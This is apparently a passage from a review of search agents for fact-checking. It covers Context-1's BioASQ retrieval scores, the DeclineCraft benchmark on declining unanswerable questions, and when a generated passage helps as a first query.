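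*BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* tests Context-1, a model with 20 billion parameters built for this kind of search. It breaks a question into parts, searches, and discards irrelevant passages to make room for new ones. In the paper's own tests on biomedical questions, Context-1 had a Recall@100 of 45.3%, compared with 40.6% for the best merged search and 37.3% for BM25. It was worse at putting a relevant document first. In the fourth official batch, its mean average precision was 0.1538, against 0.1951 for BM25 with the same rerankers. The software around the model had to be built from a published description, so a better setup might score higher. For a claim checker, these results suggest using an agent to collect candidate pages and a separate method to rank them.

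Searching longer can also make a system less likely to decline to answer when the evidence is missing. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tests this with facts from the video game Minecraft, whose updates add rules that players can't work out from older ones. The benchmark has 700 questions with answers in the document store and 300 about wiki pages created after the store's cutoff. Retrieval helped models decline when they lacked an answer, but iterative search, reading ten chunks instead of five, and rewriting the query before reranking each reduced that benefit. Newer and larger models were not reliably better at declining.

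The museum fire is the same kind of case if the store dates from before November 2026. An agent that keeps searching will find more pages about the museum, but none that can settle the claim. It may then treat the lack of any mention of a fire as evidence that there wasn't one. The system needs a limit on searches, and it should compare the newest document's date with the date in the claim before giving a verdict.

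If the store contains the evidence, an agent can check claims like the two about Harsk largely without a single generated passage. The claim names the museum, the first search finds pages about it, and those pages supply better words for the next query than the model's memory could. The tests by Walters and colleagues on recently changed facts support this, since search results made the verdicts far more accurate. Errors remained when models did not open the pages, and a generated passage would not fix those.

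An agent still relies on its memory when the claim doesn't contain the right search terms. To check the inference about vaccinated hospital patients, it has to think of the base-rate fallacy or find a page that mentions it. A short generated passage can be a useful first query there, and it takes fewer resources than several rounds of searching. There is still no direct comparison of the same agent with and without a generated passage on obscure and recent claims.
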